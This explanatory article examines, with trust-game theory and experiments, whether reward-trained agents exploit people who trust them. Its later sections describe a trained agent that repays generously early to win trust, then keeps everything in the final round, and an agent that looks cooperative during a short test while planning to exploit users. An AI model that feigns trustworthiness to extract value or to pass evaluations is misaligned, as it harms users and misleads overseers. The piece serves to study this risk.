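# Do reward-maximising learned agents exploit the people who trust them?

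## What is a trust-like dealing, and when is the trusting side exploited?

A trust-like dealing is an exchange in which one side hands over something of value first and the other side then decides how much to give back. Suppose someone whose washing machine has broken asks an AI shopping assistant which model to buy. They pay for the one it recommends and have no practical way to find out whether a better machine was on sale for the same price. An honest recommendation benefits both sides, since the buyer gets a sound machine and the company behind the assistant earns a commission. Recommending the machine with the highest commission earns the company more, at the buyer's expense. Economists studied this kind of exchange long before AI shopping assistants existed. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), a review of the experimental literature, describes a "Dishonest Salesman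 Game" in which a buyer pays for a car and the salesman then hands over either a reliable one or a lemon, which earns him more.

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which shapes behaviour with a numerical reward. If that reward depends only on the agent's own gain, will an agent in the salesman's position give back what a cooperative partner would? To answer that, researchers need a setting where they can measure what each side gets.

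### The trust game

The standard example of a trust-like dealing is the game in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Two strangers each start with $10. The first, the investor (some papers say "trustor"), may send any part of the money to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. The trustee then decides how much of the tripled sum to return, and the game ends. The design rules out reputation, contracts and threats of punishment, so a selfish trustee has no reason to return anything.

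Thirty of the 32 investors trusted their trustees with some money anyway, and the average sent across all 32 was $5.16, according to a university handbook page on the experiment, EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Of the 28 trustees whose investors had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent.

Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi use four conditions from the sociologist Coleman to distinguish a trust situation from an ordinary gamble. The investor chooses freely whether to trust, the trustee acts later, the trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the investor has shown some, and full abuse leaves the investor worse off than not trusting. The washing-machine buyer's situation meets all four conditions.

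Much of the later research uses a version with ten rounds against the same partner. *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification* (Koshelev, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010) describes a form in which the investor gets a new 20 units every round, the investment triples on its way to the trustee, and both players know all the rules. The trustee gets no endowment and may repay all, some or none of the tripled amount.

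When the game is repeated, investors can defend themselves by sending less next time, and people do. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) pooled 68 studies with 8,285 participants and compared investors' behaviour in the first and last rounds. The partner's repayment rate had by far the largest influence on how investors' trust changed.

### Three yardsticks for a repayment

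Call the investment x and the repayment share r, meaning the fraction of the tripled amount that the trustee sends back. The earnings for one round of the ten-round version are then:

- investor: 20 − x + 3xr
- trustee: 3x(1 − r)

The two payoffs add up to 20 + 2x, which doesn't depend on r. So the investor alone decides how much wealth the round creates, and the trustee then has sole control over how it is divided.

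The break-even share is the repayment share at which the investor gets back exactly what was sent. Setting 3xr equal to x gives r = 1/3, whatever the size of the investment. With a general multiplier K the share is 1/K, so in a game that only doubles the money, an investor needs half of the doubled amount back. *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) proves that an investor who wants the highest expected earnings should send everything if the expected repayment share times the multiplier is above 1, and nothing if it is below 1. For example, a trustee who returns half the money, but only every second time, has an expected share of one quarter. This is below the break-even share of one third, so an investor who knows it should keep the 20 units.

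The equal-split share leaves both players with the same earnings for the round. Equating the two payoffs gives 20 − x + 3xr = 3x − 3xr, and therefore

r = (4x − 20) / (6x).

If the investor invests the full 20, the trustee must return 1/2 of the amount received for both players to end with the same amount, which is 30 each. For an investment of 10, the share is 1/3, the same as break-even, and each ends with 20. For an investment of 5, it is zero. Below 5, no return can make the amounts equal, because the investor has kept so much that even a trustee who returns nothing ends with less than the investor.

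Equal earnings are an awkward test of fairness when the investor sends between 5 and 10 units. If the investor sends 8 and the trustee equalises, a quarter of the 24 units comes back and both finish with 18, but the investor has still lost 2 units by trusting. The test works well only when the investor has sent a lot.

The third yardstick is based on what people actually do. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications of the Berg game with more than 23,000 participants. The mean repayment share was 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114, according to *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026). That mean is only about a third of a standard deviation above break-even. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes a similar conclusion from a 2003 survey by the economist Camerer, that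 the return to trust "is around zero".

The table applies these shares to a single round of the ten-round version, with earnings in units.

| Repayment share | Investor / trustee, 10 sent | Investor / trustee, 20 sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 30 | 0 / 60 |
| 1/3 (break-even) | 20 / 20 | 20 / 40 |
| 0.372 (human average) | 21.2 / 18.8 | 22.3 / 37.7 |
| 1/2 | 25 / 15 | 30 / 30 |
| 2/3 | 30 / 10 | 40 / 20 |

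The human figure comes from single encounters, so it is a rough guide to what people do over ten rounds with one partner, and Johnson and Mislin found that repayment depends on the multiplier. The figure also counts some plain generosity as repaid trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Cox in which some trustees received comparable sums without any investor having chosen to trust them. They still gave away $2.06 on average, compared with $4.94 in the real trust game.

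### When the trustee has money too

In Berg's original game the trustee also starts with $10, which raises the share the trustee must return for an equal split. If the investor sends x and the trustee returns a fraction r of the tripled money, the investor earns 10 − x + 3xr and the trustee earns 10 + 3x(1 − r). These are equal at r = 2/3 for every investment. EconPort's *Investment Game* works through the case of full trust, in which the investor sends all $10 and the trustee then holds $40. Repaying $10 restores the investor's starting position, and repaying $20, two thirds of the tripled money, leaves both players with the same amount. Returning half, which gives an equal split after a full investment in the ten-round version, would leave Berg's investor with $15 and the trustee with $25.

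Splitting the gain equally can also make two thirds the fair return, even if the trustee starts with nothing. In *Effects of sex and sex-related facial traits on trust and trustworthiness*, an investor could entrust 50 points, which became 150, and the paper treats a return of 100 as the fairest choice because each side then gains 50. The equal-split formula above instead splits total earnings, which include the investor's starting money. For the ten-round game, the rest of the argument can use equal earnings, which requires less of the trustee, a return of at most 1/2 rather than 2/3.

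Studies also calculate the repayment share differently. *The determinants of trust*, a study of six OECD countries, gave both players 10 units and let trustees repay out of their own endowment as well. It therefore divides the repayment by 3x + 10, where x is the investment, instead of the usual 3x. A trustee who returns 15 units on an investment of 10 scores 0.375 on this scale and 0.5 on the usual one. An agent's repayment share can be compared with a human average only if both use the same denominator.

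### A strong and a weak form of exploitation

Exploitation means keeping returns that a cooperative partner would share. In its strong form, the investor ends up with less than if they had never invested. This happens in a single round when the repayment share is below 1/3, and over ten rounds when the investor earns less in total than the 200 units they would have had without investing.

In the weak form of exploitation, the investor gains something, but less than a fair share. After a full investment, this covers repayments between 1/3 and 1/2. If the investor sends everything in all ten rounds and the trustee always splits equally, each earns 300. An investor who ends such a game with 220 has made a profit, but earned 80 less than equal splits would have given.

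A single round can be judged differently from the whole game. Suppose a trustee returns half of a full investment nine times and nothing the tenth time. The last round is exploitation in the strong form, since the investor loses all 20 units. Over the whole game, the investor earns 270 and the trustee 330, which is a fairly mild case of the weak form. If a study reports only totals or only average shares, readers can miss a round like the last one.

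The weak form is also harder for an investor to resist. Under the rule of Nobandegani and colleagues, an investor who expects a repayment share even slightly above 1/3 should keep sending everything, unless a better partner is available or a smaller investment would bring better terms. Such an investor still expects to end up with more than by not investing, so comparing those two options gives them no reason to stop.

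At the human baseline of 0.372, the average person who receives a full investment ends up with about 15 units more than the investor, which is weak exploitation by the equal-split yardstick. An agent could therefore treat people no worse than other people do and still treat them unfairly.

### What the game keeps of real reliance on AI, and what it drops

The game keeps the order of moves and the lack of enforcement. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) argues that many economic transactions need trust because the two sides act at different times and enforcement is expensive. Yan and colleagues apply this to language models, with the user who delegates a task as the investor and the model as the trustee. One of their examples is asking a model for investment advice.

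The basic trust game has no language in it, only amounts of money, while an assistant can explain, reassure and promise. (The *Cheap Talk* experiment added non-binding communication.) The game also has almost no room for expertise, since sending money back takes no skill. *A Model of Trust* (2022) lists ability, benevolence and integrity as the grounds on which people judge someone trustworthy, and acknowledges that the game is badly suited to studying ability. Other designs leave more room for expertise. The experiment in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* is much closer to a user's situation with an assistant. A player had to bet on blue or green knowing only the odds, while an adviser received a tip about the actual outcome that was right 80% of the time, and held up a coloured card as advice.

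A user who relies on an assistant's expertise can lose money because the assistant was wrong, without anyone gaining. In the trust game, by contrast, the trustee keeps whatever the investor does not get back. Yan and colleagues count it as a betrayal of trust when a model fails, hallucinates or misleads, but only a loss that serves the agent's reward or its developer's income is exploitation in the sense of the game.

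The trust game differs from asking an assistant for advice in two further ways. The investor sees the exact repayment after every round and can react to it, whereas the washing-machine buyer may never learn what the alternatives were, so the trusting side has more protection in the game than in life. But the trustee also profits directly from every unit it keeps, whereas an assistant keeps no money itself. The assistant's developer may or may not earn from bad advice, and the training may have rewarded something other than money, such as users' approval. Results from the trust game therefore apply best to agents that developers actually reward for what they extract from the other side. Applying them to other assistants requires first establishing what the reward was.

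### What training on reward means

Duncan and colleagues, following Sutton and Barto's textbook, describe reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent interacts with an environment, learns from experience and adapts its behaviour to maximise accumulated reward. When the agent is a trustee, the state is the information it has when it acts, for instance all investments and repayments so far. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, here a repayment share. The reward is a number the agent receives after acting.

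Training starts from a more or less arbitrary policy. The agent plays many games, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody instructs the agent to cheat or to share. It ends up with the repayment habit that brought the most reward in training, or the best one the algorithm found.

How a trained trustee behaves then depends on what its reward counts. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the same framework to train two trustees to play a game of this kind against people, one for its own gain and the other for a fair outcome. The selfish agent's reward in round t is just the money it keeps, 3xₜ(1 − rₜ).

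How much the future matters depends on two more quantities. The horizon is the number of rounds over which the agent's reward is added up, here ten. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round's reward counts against this round's. Seen from the first round, the agent's training pushes it to maximise

3x₁(1 − r₁) + γ · 3x₂(1 − r₂) + γ² · 3x₃(1 − r₃) + … + γ⁹ · 3x₁₀(1 − r₁₀).

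With γ = 0, only the current round counts. With γ = 0.9, a unit kept in the tenth round is worth about 0.39 of a unit kept in the first, and with γ = 1, all rounds weigh the same. The sum does not include the investor's earnings. They can affect the agent's behaviour only indirectly, because an investor who has done badly may send a smaller x in the remaining rounds.

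## When does it pay a reward-maximising agent to give anything back?

A trustee trained only to maximise its own earnings has a reason to send money back only if the investor may then send more in a later round. In a single-round game, it therefore repays nothing, and an investor who expects this sends nothing. The investor ends with 20 and the trustee with 0, whereas full trust and an equal split would have given them 30 each.

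### When the game has no fixed end

Now suppose the two play on with no fixed last round. The investor sends the same amount x every time, and stops for good the first time the repayment share falls below some agreed r. If the trustee keeps to the agreement, it earns 3x(1 − r) in every round. With the discount factor γ, that stream is worth

3x(1 − r) · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 3x(1 − r) / (1 − γ).

If it keeps everything instead, it earns 3x once and then nothing. Putting off the betrayal doesn't change the comparison, because the trustee faces the same choice in every round. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when (1 − r)/(1 − γ) is 1 or more, which means

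r ≤ γ.

If the investment is 20 and the agreed share is one half, then at γ = 0.9 keeping the agreement is worth 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300 and betrayal is worth 60, so a reward-maximising agent keeps the agreement. At γ = 0.4, keeping it is worth only 30/(1 − 0.4) = 50, so the agent betrays and takes the 60.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. If the agent counts all rounds equally but the game has a 25% chance of stopping after each one, γ is in effect 0.75. If the chance of stopping is 75%, γ is 0.25, and the maximiser honours no agreement to return more than a quarter of what it receives. The investor needs at least a third of that amount to avoid a loss, so no agreement can satisfy both.

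Repayment by simulated learners depends on γ in a similar way. In *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), two learning agents took turns as investor and trustee, and the trustee could repay either half or nothing. Trust and repayment became common only when γ was high and the agents gave new experience much less weight than old experience.

At γ = 0.9, both sides would accept any share between 1/3 and 0.9, and the condition doesn't determine which. Many outcomes are also possible when the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse than if they had both cooperated when both defect, is repeated forever. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, note that any feasible average payoffs that leave neither player worse off than mutual defection can then arise in an equilibrium, a pattern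 of play from which neither gains by deviating alone.

The maximiser earns less as r rises, so it does best by returning the lowest share that keeps the investor in, just above 1/3. Repetition stops the trustee from taking the investor's stake, but the trustee still keeps nearly the whole gain.

The investor can raise the share by insisting on a minimum. If the investor is certain to walk away from anything below half, any reward-maximising trustee with a discount factor γ of at least 1/2 will return half. But walking away from a share of 0.4 leaves the investor worse off than accepting it, and a trustee that has learned this can offer 0.4.

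A trustee that can't fine-tune its repayments can still return the break-even share on average by cheating now and then. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) studies a patient seller who meets a new buyer in every period and supplies either high or low effort. If the seller could bind itself in advance, its best promise would be high effort with probability c/(b + c), where b is what a buyer gains from high effort and c is what he loses from low effort. This probability is just high enough that buyers keep buying. In the trust game with 20 sent and a choice between repaying half and nothing, b is 10 and c is 20, so the best promise is to repay two times in three. The expected share repaid is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the break-even share.

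### When both sides know the last round

If both players know the game lasts ten rounds, a reward-maximising trustee keeps everything in round ten, because returning money can't earn it more later. An investor who understands this sends nothing in round ten, whatever the trustee did in round nine. The trustee therefore has no reason to return anything in round nine either, so the investor sends nothing then too. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so the investor never sends anything.

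How much the agent values future rewards makes no difference here. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on gossip among language-model agents, proves this for a repeated donation game with discounted returns. At every step, donating reduces the donor's immediate reward and leaves its future rewards unchanged, so the discount factor γ doesn't affect the choice.

Kreps and colleagues found the theory's prediction that players never cooperate "disturbing", because in a very large number of experiments both players cooperated for at least some time and earned more than the theory allowed. They explain this by supposing that one player thinks there is a small chance, δ, that the other plays "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A selfish player then gains by imitating tit for tat, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it isn't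 playing that strategy and end the cooperation.

They prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game nearly every round is cooperative. The limit can be high. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. With δ at 10%, their formula guarantees full cooperation only while more than 73 rounds remain, and only in equilibria that can't be improved for both players. They admit that the bounds are loose.

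The trust game works in a similar way. Suppose the investor sends 20 or nothing, the trustee repays half or nothing, and the trustee has a probability p of being an honest type who always repays half.

In the last round a selfish trustee keeps everything. Investing gains 10 if the trustee is honest and loses 20 otherwise, so the investor needs the probability of honesty, p, to be at least 2/3. One round earlier a lower p is enough, because a selfish trustee now has something to gain from a good record. That trustee repays just often enough that an investor who sees a repayment raises p to 2/3. If p = 4/9, the selfish trustee repays with probability 0.4. The overall chance of repayment is then 4/9 + 5/9 × 0.4 = 2/3, just enough to make investing worthwhile. Each additional round multiplies the required p by 2/3, so with ten rounds to go it is (2/3)¹⁰, less than 2%.

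Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out this kind of equilibrium for a monopolist that can fight or tolerate new competitors. Fighting loses money in the short run. But if competitors see even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting, they stay out as long as more than ten rounds remain, because even a monopolist that hates fighting would fight to protect its reputation. Kreps and Wilson describe the early losses as an investment. They also show that if the monopolist discounts the future heavily enough, it gives in to the first competitor.

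Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can survive even when each player knows the other is selfish, provided neither is sure what the other knows. One player pretends to be an honest partner in the hope of deceiving the other, who sees through the pretence but cooperates anyway because they benefit from doing so. So a user who suspects an agent of being selfish may still have good reason to rely on it for a while, though it is difficult to know when to stop.

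Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with people in an eight-round lending game. Most borrowers earned more by reneging, but the experimenters set a small chance that a borrower's payoffs favoured repaying. The theory predicts that selfish borrowers repay at first and renege more and more often towards the end. After many repetitions of the eight-round game, people played roughly that way, except that borrowers stayed honest for longer and repaid more often than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by supposing that lenders assumed an additional 17% chance that the borrower preferred to repay. In the half-or-nothing game above, a 17% chance of honesty is enough to make a selfish trustee always repay in the first five of ten rounds.

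*The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (Ochs and Neral, 1992) reports much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt with the same payoffs. When Ochs and Neral changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. It is safer to rely on the theory's general prediction, honesty first and betrayal later, than on its prediction of exactly when betrayal begins.

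### A three-round example

The reputation models assume an investor who calculates probabilities. An investor who follows a simple rule of thumb can make the trustee behave the same way, and the calculation is short.

The investor receives 20 units in each of three rounds and sends 10 in the first. In each later round, it sends 20 if the trustee has just repaid half or more, 10 if the trustee repaid a quarter, and 4 if the trustee repaid nothing. The trustee has learned this rule over many training games and can repay half, a quarter or nothing. It weights all three rounds equally (γ = 1).

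In the third and final round, the maximiser keeps everything, which is 60, 30 or 12 units depending on whether the investor sent 20, 10 or 4.

In round two, after an investment of 20, the options are:

- repay half: 30 now and 60 in round three, 90 in all
- repay a quarter: 45 now and 30 later, 75 in all
- repay nothing: 60 now and 12 later, 72 in all

Repaying half is best, including after an investment of 10 (15 + 60 = 75) or 4 (6 + 60 = 66).

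In round one, therefore, repaying half brings 15 + 90 = 105, repaying a quarter brings 22.5 + 75 = 97.5, and repaying nothing brings 30 + 66 = 96. The maximiser repays half in each of the first two rounds and nothing in the third.

The table compares it with a short-sighted maximiser, for which γ = 0, and with a partner who always repays half.

| Trustee | Investments | Repayment shares | Trustee earns | Investor earns |
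|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking maximiser | 10, 20, 20 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 15 + 30 + 60 = 105 | 25 + 30 + 0 = 55 |
| Short-sighted maximiser | 10, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 30 + 12 + 12 = 54 | 10 + 16 + 16 = 42 |
| Partner who always repays half | 10, 20, 20 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 15 + 30 + 30 = 75 | 25 + 30 + 30 = 85 |

An investor who never invests ends with 60, so both maximisers exploit the investor in the strong form. The forward-looking one earns almost twice as much as the short-sighted one. It also creates the same total as the cooperative partner, 160 units, but 30 more of them go to the trustee instead of the investor.

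After two rounds the forward-looking maximiser and the cooperative partner have identical records, so an investor who began by thinking the two types equally likely should still think so. The investor has 55 units by then, 15 more than from not investing, but this good start rules out only the short-sighted maximiser. A tester who certified an agent as cooperative after watching it for two rounds would have no evidence that it wasn't a forward-looking maximiser.

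A reward-maximising agent is generous early on so that it can take more later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled people whose motives are uncertain and who become credible by being consistently useful, and described when it benefits them to "cash in" on that reputation. Dezfouli and colleagues also found this pattern when their selfish agent played against people.

### How much depends on the investor's rule

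The example gives the investor a fixed rule that the trustee knows, which favours the trustee. The rule is also very forgiving, because one repayment of half restores full trust, however small the investment was. Over three rounds the maximiser has little time to use this. Over ten rounds, with the same rule and the same starting investment, its best plan is quite different. It repays half in round one, takes everything in round two, and receives 4 units in round three. It then repays 6 of the resulting 12, which restores the investment to 20, and takes everything again in round four. It repeats these last two steps until the end, so that in total it takes everything five times and makes four repayments of 6 units after the first round.

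The trustee earns 339 this way and the investor earns 113, whereas the investor would have earned 200 by never investing. The longer relationship has made the investor worse off. The known end isn't the cause, because at an investment of 20 the trustee gets 60 + 6γ over two rounds by taking everything and then repairing the damage, but 30 + 30γ by repaying half twice. The first amount is larger for every discount factor γ up to 1.

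An unforgiving investor fares much better. Suppose the investor sends 10 in the first round and 20 in each later round, but stops for good if the trustee ever repays less than half. Over ten rounds, the maximiser repays half nine times and takes everything in round ten. It earns 315 and the investor earns 265. That is well above the 200 the investor would get by sending nothing, but less than the 295 it would get from a partner who always repays half. The rule would be too harsh in practice if honest trustees sometimes made mistakes, because a single slip would end a good relationship.

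Another common precaution is to start small and raise the stakes gradually. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) study this strategy in *Building trust*, using games with an infinite horizon in which investors don't know how trustworthy the other side is. Starting small limits what a short-sighted trustee can take in the first round, but it doesn't help the investor identify a patient one. In the three-round example, the maximiser repaid half of the small first investment because a larger one would follow.

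An investor who learns from experience can also be exploited. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a learner who mostly chooses whatever has had the best average payoff so far. They prove that in some games an opponent who plans ahead can earn more against such a learner than by announcing its best fixed strategy in advance, and that the advantage grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The planner exploits the learner's long memory, since a good past average keeps the learner cooperating after conditions have changed. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), a stricter class, the "no-swap-regret" learners, limits the planner's total to roughly what that fixed strategy would earn.

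### How much depends on a known end

Backward induction works only if both players know which round is the last, know that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that even a very small departure from this condition makes cooperation possible. An investor could therefore gain by keeping the end uncertain, if betrayal has lasting consequences. Against the forgiving rule above, the maximiser would keep taking and repairing even if the end were uncertain.

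A trained system might also fail to reason backwards from the end of a game, even when it knows when the end will come. The best evidence comes from general-purpose language models playing cooperation games, mostly the prisoner's dilemma, and the results vary widely between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models over ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round nine and never in round ten, which looks very much like what a forward-looking maximiser would do. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always in round one and still did so about 56 to 57% of the time in round ten. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

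Smaller models may not look ahead at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed more in games with no fixed end than in games with one, so the description of the horizon affected its behaviour. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested.

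*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that the game would stop after each round. Google's Gemini models became less forgiving as that chance rose from 10% to 25%, and at 75% they defected, as a maximiser with a low effective discount factor γ would. OpenAI's models became more forgiving between 10% and 25%, though in theory they should have become less so.

A selfish player can have reason to cooperate in the last round of a game if it thinks more rounds are likely, so high cooperation in that round isn't always a sign of failing to reason backwards. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without being told how long it would last, and their average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round.

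None of these experiments trained a model on the payoffs of the game it was playing. They are evidence that a learned agent can respond to the horizon in ways the theory doesn't predict, but they can't show what an agent trained on its own payoffs would do. Such an agent doesn't need to reason backwards. If every training game lasts ten rounds and the agent can tell which round it is in, the training algorithm will reinforce keeping everything in round ten, because that brings more reward than repaying.

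### When other users are watching

In the cases so far, a trustee that betrays an investor loses only that investor's business. If later investors can see how the trustee treated earlier ones, it stands to lose much more. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) analyses a long-lived player who meets a series of partners. If the partners see any chance that this player is irrevocably committed to the strategy it would most like to be known for, a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much as that commitment would bring, or more.

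They add that the result needs modifying when one side moves first, as in the trust game. A buyer who never buys learns nothing about what the seller would have done, so the seller can't start building a reputation without some initial trust. Pei's version of the repeated trust game has an equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the seller, who earns nothing.

Even when reputation works well, it mainly benefits the seller. Pei assumes that every seller is tempted to cheat and that buyers don't know how strongly. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, sellers build up a reputation and then use some of it up by cheating. In the equilibria Pei constructs, they can then rebuild it. Except for those with the strongest and the weakest temptation, sellers deliver high effort exactly c/(b + c) of the time. In the half-or-nothing trust game this means repaying two times in three, so buyers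 gain nothing on average. An audience of other users therefore protects against constant theft, but it needn't raise the repayment share above break-even.

With real users, whether the agent has reason to give anything back depends largely on whether anyone can observe the outcome. The washing-machine buyer, for example, would have nothing to tell the next customer. It also depends on the horizon the developer chose for training. A company may care about losing customers next year, but if the agent's reward covers only a single conversation, those losses don't affect it. The last profitable decision in each conversation is then a last round, even if the same user comes back every week. Counting repeat business in the reward would lengthen the horizon, but unless the reward also counted what users gain, the agent would still have no reason to give back more than it takes to keep them as customers.

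## What happened when a trained agent played the trust game against people?

In theory, a reward-maximising trustee repays early, while repayment still brings in larger investments, and keeps everything at the end. Dezfouli and colleagues tested how such an agent treats real investors in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They trained two trustees for the ten-round game. The MAX agent learned to earn as much as possible for itself, and the FAIR agent learned to equalise the two sides' total earnings. Each agent then played against people who were earning real money.

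### How the agents learned to play

Training the agents took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with human players, so Dezfouli and colleagues built a simulated investor and trained the agents against it.

The researchers first collected data on how people invest. They recruited 232 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, to play as investors against a trustee that repaid at random. They call this the "random investor" condition and describe the investor as choosing at random. That must be a slip, since the same passage shows how people's investments depended on what the trustee had just repaid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused the human data in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* and correctly described the trustee as random.

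People generally invested more after the trustee had repaid a larger share.

The second step was to fit a recurrent neural network to these records. Such a network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. This one had only three memory cells. After each round, it updated its summary of the game and gave a probability for each of five ranges for the next investment: 0–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–16 or 17–20 units. Training adjusted the network to give high probabilities to the ranges that contained people's actual investments.

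In the third step, the agents learned to play trustee against this network by deep Q-learning, in which a second neural network estimates how much reward will follow each available action over the rest of the game. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes tries one at random. It could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Before choosing, it received the current investment, the round number, the simulated investor's running summary and the prediction based on that summary. Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings and evaluated the resulting agents over 15,000 simulated games.

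Finally, the trained agents played new people from Mechanical Turk, 209 against MAX and 155 against FAIR. These people made the investment decisions, while the simulated investor only tracked each game and gave the agent a running summary, so the agent could respond to that person's history.

In the trust game, the agent adapted its repayments to each investor, but it had learned how to do so beforehand, from a model of other people. A news release by CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, describes a machine that found people's vulnerabilities as it gained insight from their responses, which is true of the trust game only in this limited sense.

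### What the two rewards counted

After every round, MAX received a reward of

3 × investment − repayment,

which is simply the money it kept. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the aim as the largest sum over the whole game, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1.

FAIR received nothing in the first nine rounds. After the tenth, its reward was

−|trustee's total earnings − investor's total earnings|.

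If a game ended with 260 units for the agent and 240 for the person, the agent's reward was −20. The reward was the same if the totals were reversed, because it penalised giving away too much as well as keeping too much. The best possible reward was zero.

Both agents learned by the same method against the same simulated investor, with the same five repayments to choose from, so the difference in how they treated people must come mainly from the reward. Such a clean comparison is hard to find outside a laboratory because two AI products usually differ in many other ways.

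### How MAX and FAIR treated people

MAX earned significantly more from people than either FAIR or the random trustee (P < 0.001). The gap between the two players' earnings was significantly smaller in games with FAIR than in games with MAX or the random trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues report making these comparisons with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired measurements. Since the groups consisted of different people, they probably mean the related rank-sum test, which they used in another of their experiments.

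MAX began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. Its initial repayments depended on the investor. If someone sent very little in the early rounds, about 4 of the 20 units, MAX repaid up to 75%. This was a cheap way to win trust. An investment of 4 becomes 12, so repaying three quarters costs the agent 9 units, while a later investment of 20 gives it 60. The forgiving investor in the ten-round example above created the same opportunity.

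MAX repaid nothing in the last round, so anyone who sent money then lost all of it. In theory nobody should send money in that round, but *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017), which analyses the same ten-round game between human players, notes that people typically invest and return substantial amounts.

FAIR repaid more than MAX, and people's investments rose over the rounds. When people sent about 10 units, FAIR returned around 30%, which left each side with roughly 20 for the round, so the investor only broke even. FAIR couldn't choose 30% in any single round, so this must be an average of repayments such as 25% and 50%. When people sent less than 5 units, too little for an equal split, FAIR repaid a high share in the early rounds, much as MAX did. This encouraged larger investments, which FAIR could later use to balance the totals. Zhang and colleagues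 also report that people kept investing heavily even though FAIR's repayment rate fell from the third round onwards, and that both sides ended with high earnings.

Both agents would therefore have repaid a cautious investor generously at the start, so an early repayment of 75% was poor evidence of which agent the investor was facing.

Dezfouli and colleagues also didn't compare MAX with human trustees, or with a simple rule such as repaying half until the last round and then keeping everything. MAX earned more than a trustee that repaid at random and more than one trained to equalise earnings, but neither was designed to earn money. A trustee that chooses evenly among the five repayments returns half on average, which is more generous than people usually are. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward training produced a selfish trustee that could manage people's trust, but it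 doesn't show whether MAX did this better than a selfish person would have.

### Did the people who played MAX lose money?

MAX kept returns that a cooperative partner would have shared. Dezfouli and colleagues show investors' earnings only as bars in a chart, so the text gives no figure to compare with the 200 units people would have had by never investing. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent earned an average of 273 units against people. This is consistent with the supplement to the PNAS article, where Dezfouli and colleagues plot MAX's earnings when playing the simulated investor on a scale marked from 260 to 300. They also report that the agents did slightly worse against people than in simulation.

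The investor's total can be worked out from the agent's if the size of the investments is known. Each round creates 20 units plus twice the investment, so over ten rounds the two players share 200 + 2S, where S is the sum of all investments. If the agent took 273, the investor had

200 + 2S − 273 = 2S − 73.

This is below 200 when S is below 136.5, so people lost money on average if they sent less than 13.65 of their 20 units per round. The table shows what different average investments would mean, given that MAX earned 273.

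| Average investment per round | Overall repayment share | Investor's total |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 0 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 127 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 167 |
| 13.65 | 0.33 | 200 |
| 15 | 0.39 | 227 |
| 17.3 | 0.47 | 273 |

The first row is a lower limit, because MAX couldn't have earned 273 from smaller investments even by repaying nothing. The last row is an upper limit, because Zhang and colleagues describe a gap in the agent's favour. People's average total must therefore be between 109 and 273 units. This is enough to establish exploitation in its weak form, because people earned less on average than the agent that depended on their trust.

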